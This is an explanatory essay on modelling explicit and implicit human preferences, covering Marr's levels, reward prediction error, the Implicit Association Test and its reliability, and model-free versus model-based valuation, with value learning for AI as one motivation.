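# Modelling explicit and implicit preferences without modelling the brain, and what reward-system neuroscience adds

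## What is a software-level model of preferences?

A preference is a ranking of options that, together with a person's beliefs, helps explain what she chooses. Economists and psychologists model preferences to predict choices and to judge how well people's lives are going, and some computer scientists hope to use such models to build machines that act on human values. A software-level, or functional, model describes which quantities a mind computes and how they lead to behaviour, but not which brain tissue computes them. Researchers disagree about how much such a model can establish about what a person wants, and about what it could gain from research on the brain's reward system. This system consists of circuits involved in motivation, pleasure and learning from reward, and many of these circuits use the chemical messenger dopamine.

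A smoker says she wants to quit. One evening she sees a lighter on the kitchen table and lights a cigarette, and afterwards she says she hardly enjoyed it. A model based only on her choices will rank smoking above not smoking, while one based only on her words will reverse that ranking and wrongly predict what she does most evenings. To describe what she wants, a model has to represent the ranking she can report, whatever makes seeing the lighter prompt her to smoke, and how much pleasure she gets from smoking. It also needs a rule, which is not itself a fact about her behaviour, for deciding which of these counts as what she wants when they disagree.

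### Preference, utility, reward and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as a particular agent's evaluations of one option against another. This definition doesn't specify what counts as evidence of a preference. A smoker may state a preference for quitting but show a preference for cigarettes in her choices. Philosophers also consider the preference she would endorse after calm reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning, though there seems to be no easy way to work out what that would be. Interpreting her choices also depends on her beliefs, since reaching for a packet is evidence that she prefers to smoke only if she believes it contains cigarettes.

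A utility function is a ranking in numerical form. It gives option A a higher number than option B exactly when the person prefers A to B:

A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B)

If the smoker ranks an evening without cigarettes above an evening with one, a utility function can assign them 2 and 1, or 100 and 3, because in this simple form only the order of the numbers matters. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, but the modern term does not mean that. A utility function of this kind exists only if the person can compare any two options and her comparisons never run in a circle. The smoker's choices are hard to fit to these conditions, because at noon she ranks the smokeless evening higher, but at nine, with the lighter in view, she picks the cigarette. A modeller can keep a single ranking by treating "smoking with a lighter in view" as a separate option, but that ranking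 then records the lighter's effect without explaining it.

Learning theory works with another pair of quantities. Reward is the signal that training tries to increase, and value is the total future reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action, usually with distant rewards counting for less. Values have to come from experience, and the learner corrects them through the reward prediction error: the reward received, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give the standard formula, which in slightly plainer notation is:

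error = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the current reward, V is value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to its old estimate, so V(now) becomes V(now) + α · error.

For illustration, suppose a cigarette brings a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and all values start at 0. Each evening has two steps: she sees the lighter, and then she smokes.

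| Evening | Error at the lighter | New value of the lighter | Error at the cigarette | New value of the cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

After three evenings the lighter has a value of 0.5, although the lighter itself has never produced any reward. If it appears unexpectedly on the fourth evening, the rise in value from 0 to 0.5 is a positive prediction error, which occurs before she has touched a cigarette. If she then finds the packet empty, the error at the cigarette step is 0 − 0.875, and that step's value drops to about 0.44.

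Laboratories use even simpler versions of the rule. The model in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a 2026 experiment on monkeys, has a single value that starts each session at 0 and does not account for future rewards. A large reward counts as 1, and a small one as a fifth or a fourteenth of that, depending on the animal. The 1 is just a choice of scale, not a measure of enjoyment. The smoker can truthfully report little pleasure while the reward term in her model stays high, because "reward" here means whatever drives the learning. Her wish to quit is not part of the calculation. The update rule describes only one of at least three valuation processes that contribute to a choice, and her wish would have to act through another.

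### Marr's three levels of description

The update rule is the same on paper, in a computer or in a brain. David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the best-known account of why a description that leaves out the hardware can be a real explanation and not just a placeholder until the biology is known. He argued that fully understanding any device that processes information means understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

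The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what people think a fair bill should be: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them. A register can use decimal digits and carry when a column exceeds 9, while a binary machine writes thirty-seven as 100101 and reaches the same total by different steps. The hardware level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made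 of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method. He called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some procedures more efficient than others, but it rarely dictates one.

A software-level model of preferences covers the computational and algorithmic levels. For the smoker, the computational part might be the claim that she acts to maximize expected future reward. The algorithmic part is the stored number attached to the lighter and the rule that updates it. A procedure that worked out the consequences of each cigarette afresh would be a different algorithm for the same task. Bech and colleagues review evidence that certain midbrain dopamine neurons fire much as the prediction error would require, but this evidence belongs to the hardware level.

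A model that leaves out the hardware can still describe processes inside the head. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr's levels are three ways of analysing one mechanism, not a division between wholes and their parts. Researchers can also study the algorithmic level without brain recordings, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. Marr reports that evidence mainly from perception experiments showed him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes used the wrong algorithm. They changed the algorithm but kept their account of what the brain was computing. Marr was wary of inferring the algorithm from the firing of neurons without already having a clear idea of what needs computing.

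Marr also held that some phenomena make sense only at the lowest level. For example, the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube, by contrast, is a line drawing that seems to flip between two three-dimensional shapes. A bistable circuit in the brain must be involved, but few people would accept an explanation that never mentioned the two shapes. Modelling the smoker without her neurons assumes that her evening at the kitchen table is more like the cube than the afterimage. This is reasonable, since any sensible account of what happened would include the lighter, the cigarette and her resolution. The assumption could still fail in places, for instance where nicotine acts directly on the learning machinery.

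Marr's top level, the computational level, raises another difficulty, which matters more for preferences than for vision. Bechtel and Shagrir note that scholars read this level in several incompatible ways. On their reading, it describes the function a system actually computes and the features of its environment that make that function appropriate. Bayesian models of thought, which treat people as approximately ideal reasoners under uncertainty, instead start from the function a system *should* compute and assume that the real system comes close. For the smoker, this approach assumes that lighting up more or less serves her ends. Describing what she actually computes avoids that assumption but gives no way to tell a want from a slip. Marr could derive addition from conditions that everyone accepts for totalling a bill, but no one has a comparable list from which to derive the smoker's true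 ranking.

### Predicting what she will do and finding out what she wants

Suppose the friend now wonders whether to hide the lighter. A model made of stored values might predict the smoker's evenings almost perfectly. She smokes when the lighter is in view and usually doesn't when it is hidden. The friend can conclude that hiding the lighter will work, but even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle whether hiding it would be kind. That depends on whether the smoker wants to quit or only talks about quitting to please her doctor.

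*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a neater example from Less Is More, a test for young children. A child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and receives the treats from the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A model fitted to their pointing would predict their choices well but would wrongly imply that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers who ran the test did not report how the children reacted to failing repeatedly, so Sotala can only presume, plausibly, that they were unhappy. He also cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who desires the drug and desires not to desire it. A single ranking of options cannot represent the second desire.

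The distinction is central to one plan for making AI systems safe. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a system that observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to those preferences. In the version of the inference problem that Christiano calls easy, the system has infinite computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, so forecasting is no longer an obstacle. The inference is still hard because the system has to find a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, that is better than the human policy it learns from. If it copied the smoker's policy perfectly, it would copy the smoking too.

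Some economists would deny that there are two jobs here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a behaviourist reading of revealed preference theory, the approach that derives preferences from observed choices. On this reading, preferences are only patterns in choices and do not cause them. The smoker's preference for smoking would just mean that she smokes when given the chance, and it would make no sense to ask whether she *really* wants to. Critics reply that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and that people have preferences between things they could never choose between, such as winning or losing a lottery. The smoker may well wish she had never started, but no choice open to her now could show that, and the only way to find out is to ask her. A behaviourist can reasonably treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour, but then has to explain how much weight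 to give it against her choice to smoke.

### From economics to machines that learn values

Treating preferences as a black box began in economics. Economists had largely agreed that people's decisions aim at pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only how people rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew", defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether. Most economists have not followed him that far, and today many again think of a preference as something in the mind. They still often leave the causes of choice unexamined, because they can answer their questions without them. A tobacco company that wants to know how a higher price will affect sales doesn't need to know whether its customers wish they could stop. Some economists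 have since developed this reasoning into an argument, on principle, against using evidence from the brain.

The difference matters more for a machine that is supposed to act on someone's behalf. In September 2011 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2011), published an interview with its new research fellow Luke Muehlhauser that listed "value extraction" among the topics relevant to Friendly AI, the project of building AI with goals that are good for people. The following year Muehlhauser and Louie Helm surveyed the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, to support their view that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories based on ideal preferences, the preferences a person would have under better conditions for thinking. Muehlhauser also suggested that people might have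 a hidden utility function behind their inconsistent choices.

Sotala grants that the black-box model of preferences serves economists well, since it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it. But he objects that a preference with no internal structure cannot represent inner conflict or a person's experience, or explain how her values change or extend to new circumstances. He proposes instead that human values are mental concepts that carry the brain's value function, in the learning-theory sense, through the good or bad feelings attached to them. Most of that definition is still at the software level, although he draws on neuroscience for the finding that wanting a thing and liking it are separable. He tentatively conjectures that what people like matters more for value learning than what they merely want, which would count against treating a cigarette the smoker wants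 but doesn't enjoy as something she values.

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* takes a more radical position. The outline argues that preferences mostly come after decisions and do not produce them, so inferring preferences from behaviour is the wrong task. It proposes that researchers instead study how the brain generates decisions and what makes experiences feel good or bad, and concludes that "this is now a neuroscience problem".

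## How do implicit preferences differ from explicit ones?

Psychologists distinguish explicit preferences, which a person can report and reason with, from implicit ones, which show in automatic responses or choices and which the person need not report, notice or endorse. For example, a smoker's wish to quit is explicit, but an implicit preference for smoking may make her reach for a lighter when she sees one. Psychologists can study implicit preferences without recording brain activity, and most of their tests need only a keyboard and an accurate clock. But researchers use "implicit" in at least four senses, and evidence that a preference is implicit in one sense is often not evidence that it is implicit in the others.

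### Four meanings of "implicit"

Some preferences are merely unreported. A smoker who talks about quitting only to please her doctor knows that she would rather continue smoking. She may have thought hard about it, but she has kept it to herself.

Something is unconscious if the person couldn't report it even when trying to be candid. *Implicit and Explicit Preferences for Physical Attractiveness in a Romantic Partner* (Eastwick, Eagly and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which participants were shown a friend's name too briefly to notice it. They then reported more commitment to the goals that friend had for them than people who weren't shown the name, but they couldn't report what had strengthened that commitment.

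An automatic evaluation comes to mind quickly and without the person intending it, but she may be fully aware of it. During the 2000 US presidential election, people took a speed test of their attitudes to George Bush and Al Gore and also stated their views. Most people automatically preferred the candidate they said they preferred. *What moderates implicit explicit consistency* reports a correlation of .86 between the test results and the stated views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

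Finally, an observer may infer a preference from a choice. Suppose a woman spends a week comparing pension funds and picks a cautious one. An economist could use her choice to estimate how much return she will give up for safety, although she has never stated a figure. She chose deliberately and could explain why.

Tests that psychologists call implicit measures are meant to detect automatic evaluations. A person's score doesn't show whether she is unaware of the evaluation or is hiding it.

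### Turning reaction times into a score

Psychologists mostly write about attitudes, which are evaluations of a thing as good or bad. The best-known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), compares attitudes to two things, so its result is close to a preference. Perugini (2005), in *Predictive models of implicit and explicit attitudes*, used it to compare attitudes to smoking and exercise.

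The test has five steps. The participant first practises sorting words about smoking and exercise with two keys, and then does the same with pleasant and unpleasant words. In the third step, she sorts all four kinds of word, pressing one key for smoking or pleasant words and the other for exercise or unpleasant words. In the fourth, she practises again with the keys for one of the pairs swapped. In the fifth, she sorts all four kinds again, but smoking now shares a key with unpleasant words and exercise with pleasant words. If she finds smoking unpleasant, she should be quicker in the fifth step than in the third.

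The simplest score is the difference between her average times:

score = time(smoking + unpleasant) − time(smoking + pleasant)

A negative score means that she evaluates smoking less favourably than exercise. Non-smokers in Perugini's study averaged −214 milliseconds and smokers −89. The smokers' scores were less negative, but on average they still favoured exercise over smoking, as did their questionnaire ratings.

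People who respond slowly tend to produce larger differences, so later versions of the test calculate a score called D by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the person's response times, a measure of how widely they vary. If someone averages 700 milliseconds when smoking shares a key with unpleasant words and 850 when it shares one with pleasant words, with a standard deviation of 300, then D = (700 − 850) / 300 = −0.5. The version Perugini used in a second study also drops responses faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than 10 seconds, and replaces the time for each error with the average time for correct responses plus 600 milliseconds.

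Evaluative priming works differently. As Kurdi and Banaji, in *Implicit Person Memory*, explain, it grew out of memory experiments that compared how people respond to a word such as "butter" after seeing a related word, "bread", or an unrelated one, "democracy". In the evaluative version, a participant might see a cigarette and then a word such as "delightful" or "disgusting", and press a key to say whether the word is good or bad. If the cigarette brings a bad evaluation to mind, she should be quicker to classify bad words and slower to classify good ones. A simple score is:

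score = [time(bad word) − time(good word)] after a cigarette − [time(bad word) − time(good word)] after a neutral picture

Suppose that after seeing a picture of a cigarette, she takes 610 milliseconds to classify bad words and 640 to classify good ones, while after a neutral picture she takes 620 for both. Her score is (610 − 640) − (620 − 620) = −30 milliseconds, which suggests a mildly negative evaluation of cigarettes. Unlike in the IAT, she never has to sort the cigarette itself into a category.

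### What one person's score can show

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. Internal consistency is how well different parts of a test agree, and retest reliability is how well a person's scores agree on two occasions. Perugini gives typical values for the IAT of .80 for internal consistency and .60 for retest reliability. He reports an internal consistency of only .26 for evaluative priming, although few studies had examined it. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critic's blog post, cites lower retest figures for the IAT, with .4 for tests a few hours apart and .22 to .30 for tests a few days apart. It also cites a correlation of only about .2 between two similar IATs about race taken in the same session.

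These figures limit what anyone can conclude about an individual. The usual formula for the uncertainty in one person's score is:

standard error = standard deviation of scores across people × √(1 − reliability)

In *The IAT as a predictor of food choice*, Richetin, Perugini and colleagues (2007) gave 399 people an IAT comparing fruit with snacks. The average D score was 0.32 in favour of fruit, with a standard deviation of 0.50. If the retest reliability is .60, the standard error of one person's score is about 0.32, and a 95% range around the average score is roughly −0.30 to 0.94. With a reliability of .30, the range widens to about −0.50 to 1.14. Both ranges include zero, so an average score can't establish whether someone prefers fruit.

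Some of the change between sessions may reflect a real change in mood or circumstances rather than an error in the test, but that still makes it hard to tell what the person durably prefers. Errors tend to cancel out across people. The standard error for the average of 25 people is a fifth of the standard error for one, so researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers as groups. But one test is far from enough for a psychologist to tell an individual smoker what she "really" thinks of cigarettes.

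### Three ways to combine explicit and implicit evaluations

Perugini compared three models of how the two kinds of evaluation might jointly produce behaviour. Let E be a person's explicit evaluation of smoking and I her implicit one, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable evaluation. Let B be her tendency to smoke. In the additive model, each evaluation makes its own contribution:

B = b₀ + b₁E + b₂I

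The weights b₁ and b₂ are both positive. A more favourable automatic reaction to cigarettes makes smoking more likely by the same amount whatever the person says about them.

The double-dissociation model assigns each evaluation to a different kind of behaviour:

deliberate behaviour = d₀ + d₁E

spontaneous behaviour = s₀ + s₁I

The smoker's stated view might then predict whether she signs up for a course on quitting, while her automatic evaluation might predict whether she picks up a cigarette when she sees the lighter.

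In the multiplicative model, the effect of one evaluation depends on the other:

B = b₀ + b₁E + b₂I + b₃(E × I)

Raising I by one unit now changes B by b₂ + b₃E. If b₃ is positive, a favourable automatic reaction encourages smoking most in people who also speak well of it, and a sincere wish to quit could cancel the reaction's effect. When the behaviour is yes-or-no, such as being a smoker, B is the log-odds of that behaviour.

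Perugini's smoking study included 25 smokers and 23 non-smokers. In the additive model, which included both evaluations, only the explicit one clearly predicted who smoked. Its weight was 2.02 (standard error 0.63), compared with 0.45 (standard error 0.44) for the implicit one. Adding the product of the two raised the share of variation explained from about 55% to 60%. The estimated probability of being a smoker rose steeply with the implicit score among people whose explicit evaluation of smoking was positive, and tended to fall among those whose explicit evaluation was negative.

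Perugini counted this as support for the multiplicative model. But the product term had a p-value of .064, so a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time even if the two evaluations did not interact. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and 48 people is a small sample for detecting an interaction. The participants were also already smokers or non-smokers, so years of smoking may have shaped the smokers' evaluations.

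His second study favoured the double-dissociation model. In it, 109 people took an IAT comparing snacks with fruit, rated both on a questionnaire, and reported how much of each they usually ate. As they left, they chose a free item from two bowls. Perugini treated the reported diet as mostly deliberate behaviour and the choice from the bowls as mostly spontaneous. The IAT predicted the choice (with a weight of .24) but not clearly the diet (.14), while stated attitudes predicted the diet (.44) but not clearly the choice (.17).

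The contrast is convincing for diet but much less so for the choice from the bowls, where the two weights are close (.24 and .17). One weight can be statistically significant and another not, even when there is no reliable difference between them. When Perugini removed the two weaker links, the model's fit worsened by an amount that narrowly missed significance (p = .058).

Richetin and colleagues repeated the choice between bowls in four studies. The implicit and explicit scores each predicted what people took, and the product of the two added nothing to the prediction, which is the additive pattern. The first of the four studies closely matches Perugini's in size, average age and reliability, and may well use the same data, so the result is less independent of his than it looks. The IAT became a significant predictor only after the researchers adjusted for the season, the participants'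 sex and the order of the test's steps. Fewer than a third of people took fruit in the winter studies, but more than half did in the summer ones. Because the researchers recorded only one kind of behaviour, they couldn't test for a double dissociation.

Asking people a better question may remove the need for an implicit score. In two studies of snacking, *Do implicit measures of attitudes incrementally predict snacking behaviour* reports that implicit scores correlated with food choice but no longer significantly predicted it once the researchers controlled for how palatable people said the food was. The questionnaires in the fruit studies had combined pleasure and health in a single rating. Someone who rates chocolate as unhealthy but delicious gets a middling score, although she could easily have told the researchers which consideration would decide her choice. Similarly, "Is smoking good?"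 and "Would you enjoy a cigarette now?" are different questions for the smoker, and the answer to the second may predict much of what researchers had hoped an IAT would predict.

### Preferences for attractive partners

Eastwick and colleagues tested for a double dissociation by changing the situation while keeping the type of response the same. They asked students how attractive their ideal partner would be, and measured their implicit preference with a go/no-go task. Participants pressed a key for words meaning "attractive" and also, depending on the round, for either things they liked or things they disliked. The score was the difference in speed between the rounds, and in most of the studies people were about 30 milliseconds faster when attractiveness was paired with things they liked. Across five studies, the average correlation between implicit and stated preferences was .00.

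The researchers then tested whether either preference predicted how much a person's romantic interest depended on looks. In one study, 49 students rated photographs. Those who said they cared more about attractiveness distinguished more sharply between attractive and unattractive faces (p = .054), though only among men. The implicit score did not predict this. In another study, 174 students went on four-minute speed dates with 11 or 12 people each. The stated preference did not predict the role of looks in their romantic interest, while the implicit score had a small effect (p = .051).

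Nearly all the students were more interested in people they found more attractive. On a nine-point scale, each standard deviation in a student's own ratings of attractiveness added 1.72 points of interest among students with a weak implicit preference and 1.84 among those with a strong one. When the researchers used other people's ratings of attractiveness instead, this difference held only for men.

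In a final study, the same 71 students saw photographs and met a live partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. Stated preferences predicted their reactions to the photographs (p = .015), and implicit preferences predicted their reactions to the partner (p = .039). This is the paper's best evidence, and it fits the idea that people apply their stated standards to simple material but go by feeling when they meet someone. Still, the standardized effects on interest in the live partner were .15 for the implicit preference and .09 for the stated one. With only 71 students, that difference is weak evidence that only one of them matters.

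Larger reviews give a better idea of how well implicit scores predict in general. In 2009 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of .27 between IAT scores and various judgements, actions and bodily responses, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. Stated attitudes did somewhat better, at .36. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues reviewed studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and concluded that the IAT predicted poorly, no better than simple questions. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues reviewed 217 reports on behaviour towards social groups. The average correlation was .37 where the methods were most favourable and the test closely matched the behaviour, and .02 where they were least favourable. Implicit scores predicted controlled behaviour about as well as spontaneous behaviour, which counts against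 the double-dissociation model as a general rule, at least for behaviour towards social groups.

### One attitude or two?

If stated and automatic evaluations can predict different things, a person might have two attitudes to the same object, as the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues proposed in 2000. In their account, a smoker could have a negative explicit attitude to cigarettes and a positive implicit one, both stored in memory. The implicit attitude would guide her whenever she does not or cannot override it.

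Russell Fazio, another psychologist, argues that a person has one attitude, which can be measured in two ways. Asking her directly gives her time to consider other things, such as how her answer will sound, while timing her responses is an indirect measure that leaves less room for that. The additive pattern fits this view most naturally, because two imperfect measures of one attitude should each add some information. But Richetin and colleagues point out that another theory, in which an impulsive and a reflective system jointly produce behaviour, is compatible with all three patterns. Finding which equation fits best will therefore not settle how many attitudes there are.

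Low correlations don't settle it either. Eastwick and colleagues put the average correlation between the IAT and stated attitudes at .2 to .3. Perugini notes that such a figure could mean two separate attitudes, two different types of measure, or a failure of the tests to measure the same thing. Unreliability also holds correlations down. Two tests of exactly the same attitude can be expected to correlate at most at:

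√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Perugini cites a reliability of .20 for the go/no-go task, and the questionnaires about attractive partners had reliabilities of around .90. The square root of the product of these reliabilities gives a ceiling of about .42 on the correlation between the two measures. Eastwick and colleagues found a correlation of .00 with 451 participants in total, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation. Either the students had separate implicit and explicit preferences, or the task was measuring something other than a preference for attractive partners. Elsewhere, implicit and explicit measures correlated at .86 for Bush and Gore, .48 for smoking in Perugini's first study and .09 for snacks in his second. A theory of two attitudes has to explain why they are nearly the same in some cases and almost unrelated in others.

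Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen take a position between these two. In their model, an implicit measure registers the gut reaction that a thing sets off through associations in memory. A stated attitude is the one a person holds after checking that reaction against her other beliefs. The smoker may feel drawn to the cigarette, remember what it does to her lungs, and report a negative attitude. If she has no reason to reject the reaction, her report will match it.

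Jan De Houwer argues that implicit and explicit evaluations both draw on the same kind of stored belief, such as "smoking calms me down", rather than one drawing on associations and the other on beliefs. In his view, they differ mainly in how automatically the belief comes to mind. His account also differs from the associative one on how people learn implicit evaluations. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that an attitude is a trait like courage, a broad tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways. On his view, a reaction-time test measures one of the many mental states behind that tendency, and there is no separate implicit attitude.

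Kurdi and Banaji observe that neither De Houwer's account nor Gawronski and Bodenhausen's is yet computationally precise enough to yield falsifiable predictions. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a software-level model. A modeller can write an equation with terms for E and I without knowing whether they stand for two stored evaluations or two ways of reading one.

Even good evidence for two systems would not show that one of them is unconscious. *Attitudinal Dissociation* gives the example of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The left hemisphere may lack information about what the right is doing, but that does not mean either one is operating unconsciously. Similarly, the smoker could notice her automatic reaction every evening even if it is separate from her considered opinion.

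### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

The evidence so far concerns prediction, but people who want to help the smoker also need to know what would happen if her implicit evaluation changed. In the additive model, making her automatic reaction to cigarettes less favourable should make her less likely to smoke. Many researchers have tried to change behaviour this way. The WashU news item *Change the bias, change the behavior?* gives the example of losing weight by "dialing down a cookie bias".

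*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, using network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested against each other by linking both to a third. Procedures that paired concepts, gave people goals or strained their mental resources changed implicit scores the most. The effects were often below 0.3 of a standard deviation, and signs of bias in the literature suggested that the true effects might be smaller. Behaviour barely changed, and changes in implicit scores did not account for changes in behaviour or in stated attitudes.

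An implicit score may be related to what people do because both reflect their habits and surroundings, rather than because one causes the other. If so, training someone to respond differently on the test will not change the habit. Findings like these have added to wider doubts, and Gawronski (2019) reports that even some early supporters of implicit bias research have begun to question how much the idea explains.

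Defenders can reply that most of the studies used a single brief session and looked for short-term changes. Half an hour at a keyboard is unlikely to undo ten years of smoking, even if a smoker's automatic reaction to cigarettes is one of the causes. Noisy tests also make a causal link harder to detect, because part of any change in a person's score is error. These replies explain why the studies might have missed a real effect, but they are not evidence that there is one. A fairer trial would give smokers months of training, measure their automatic reactions repeatedly and count their cigarettes. If their reactions stayed changed but they smoked as much as before, the score would be hard to defend as a measure of what makes them smoke.

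## How do several ways of valuing an option produce one choice?

Perugini's equations have a term for each kind of evaluation, but they don't describe how a person forms each evaluation. Learning theory is more specific: an animal or a person can value an option by using an estimate learned from past reward or by working out what the option will lead to, and can also react automatically to a cue. These processes can favour different actions, but the person takes only one. An observer has to know how the processes combined to infer her preferences from that action.

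### Three valuation processes

Model-free evaluation uses a stored number for each action. The update rule for the smoker's lighter works for actions too. If Q is the stored value of pressing a lever and r is the reward that follows, then after each press:

Q becomes Q + α · (r − Q)

Suppose a rat gets cheese worth 10 from every press, α is 0.5 and the stored value Q starts at 0. Q will be 5 after one press, 7.5 after two and almost 10 after ten. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call storing a value this way caching. Looking up a number takes very little effort, but the number doesn't show where it came from. It would be the same if the lever had produced water or warmth worth 10.

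Model-based evaluation doesn't need a stored value for the lever. The animal learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and puts the two together when it has to choose:

planned value of an action = sum, over the situations it could lead to, of (probability of that situation × value of the best action there)

The value of the best next action comes from the same formula, so the calculation runs forward until it reaches an outcome. When the rat presses the lever, cheese drops into a tray, and when it goes to the tray, it eats the cheese. The planned value of pressing is therefore whatever cheese is worth to the rat now. Planning this way can take a lot of calculation. With ten possible actions at every step, looking six steps ahead means considering a million sequences.

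A cue that predicts something good triggers approach, and one that predicts something bad triggers withdrawal. These Pavlovian responses do not depend on comparing actions, and they occur whether or not they help. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams studied pigeons that had seen a disc light up before grain arrived. Most kept pecking the lit disc even when each peck cancelled the grain. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the predictions behind Pavlovian responses could come from stored values, planning or both. The smoker may lean towards the lighter before she has considered what lighting up would achieve.

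### The poisoned cheese

Suppose the rat has pressed its lever until the stored value is 10. Someone then poisons the cheese, and the rat eats a piece away from the lever and falls ill. Cheese is now worth −5 to it. The planned value of pressing drops to −5 at once, but the stored value is still 10, because the rat has not pressed the lever since. If its choices depend on a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on planning, then:

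combined value = 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10 = 1

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the rat presses.

An observer who assumes the rat maximizes a single utility function will conclude that it wants poisoned cheese. But neither process assigns poisoned cheese a positive value. Planning assigns it −5, and the other process assigns its 10 to the lever. The total is positive only because it adds an up-to-date value for the outcome to an out-of-date value for the action.

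Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the observer. Real choices are noisy, and most models turn values into probabilities with a formula called softmax. When there are two options, it is:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

A higher β means the animal chooses the better option more consistently. If β is 1, the rat presses about 73% of the time. An observer who knew β and watched thousands of these choices would calculate that poisoned cheese has a utility of 1, and the model would fit the data perfectly.

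If the weight on planning is more than two-thirds, the combined value is negative and the rat is more likely to leave the lever alone. At 0.7, for example, the total is −0.5. A modeller can also add the Pavlovian response as a third term. If the smell of cheese near the lever adds 1, that total rises to 0.5 and the rat is more likely to press. With the original weights and α at 0.1, two poisoned pieces from the lever would cut the stored value to 7.15 and the combined value to −0.14, so the rat would no longer appear to like poison.

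### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists have run experiments much like this one since the early 1980s. In a typical version, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The researchers then lower the value of the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Next, they give the rats access to the lever again but deliver no food, because rats that still received pellets would soon learn a lower stored value, as in the example. Pressing without reward fades anyway, so the researchers compare these rats with others whose food kept its value.

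Drummond and Niv (2024) explain the test as a way to distinguish between two old theories. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. If so, they should press the lever less when they no longer want the food, and also when the lever no longer produces it. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the action itself, so a change in the food's value would not affect pressing.

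Daw, Niv and Dayan review results that support each theory in different conditions. After moderate training, rats press a lever much less for devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as much as rats whose food kept its value. However, rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food tray, which is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, also seems to remain sensitive. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the main experiment the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of rats.

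These findings, which rest on behaviour alone, show that an animal can keep working for food it no longer has any use for, but they don't explain why. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that the animal could keep working because its habit is strong, its planning is weak, or both. A confused or forgetful animal would also keep working.

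### The two-step task

The devaluation test changes an outcome's value once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task for people in which values keep changing. On each of 201 trials, a participant first chooses between two options labelled with Tibetan characters. Each option leads 70% of the time to its own pair of second-stage options and 30% of the time to the other option's pair. The participant then chooses from that pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chance of winning with each second-stage option drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants always have something to learn.

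The informative trials are those on which the first choice leads to the less likely pair. Suppose option A usually leads to a pink pair and option B to a blue pair, and the participant thinks the best option in each pair has a 0.5 chance of winning. She chooses A, gets the blue pair and wins, and raises her estimate for blue to 0.7. The planned values of the first-stage options are now:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

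B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

If she plans, she should switch to B, which is the better route to blue. If she relies on stored values, she should choose A again, because she just won after choosing A and that raised its stored value.

| What happened on the last trial | Stored values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, won | repeating the first choice | repeating the first choice |
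| Usual pair, lost | switching | switching |
| Unusual pair, won | repeating the first choice | switching |
| Unusual pair, lost | switching | repeating the first choice |

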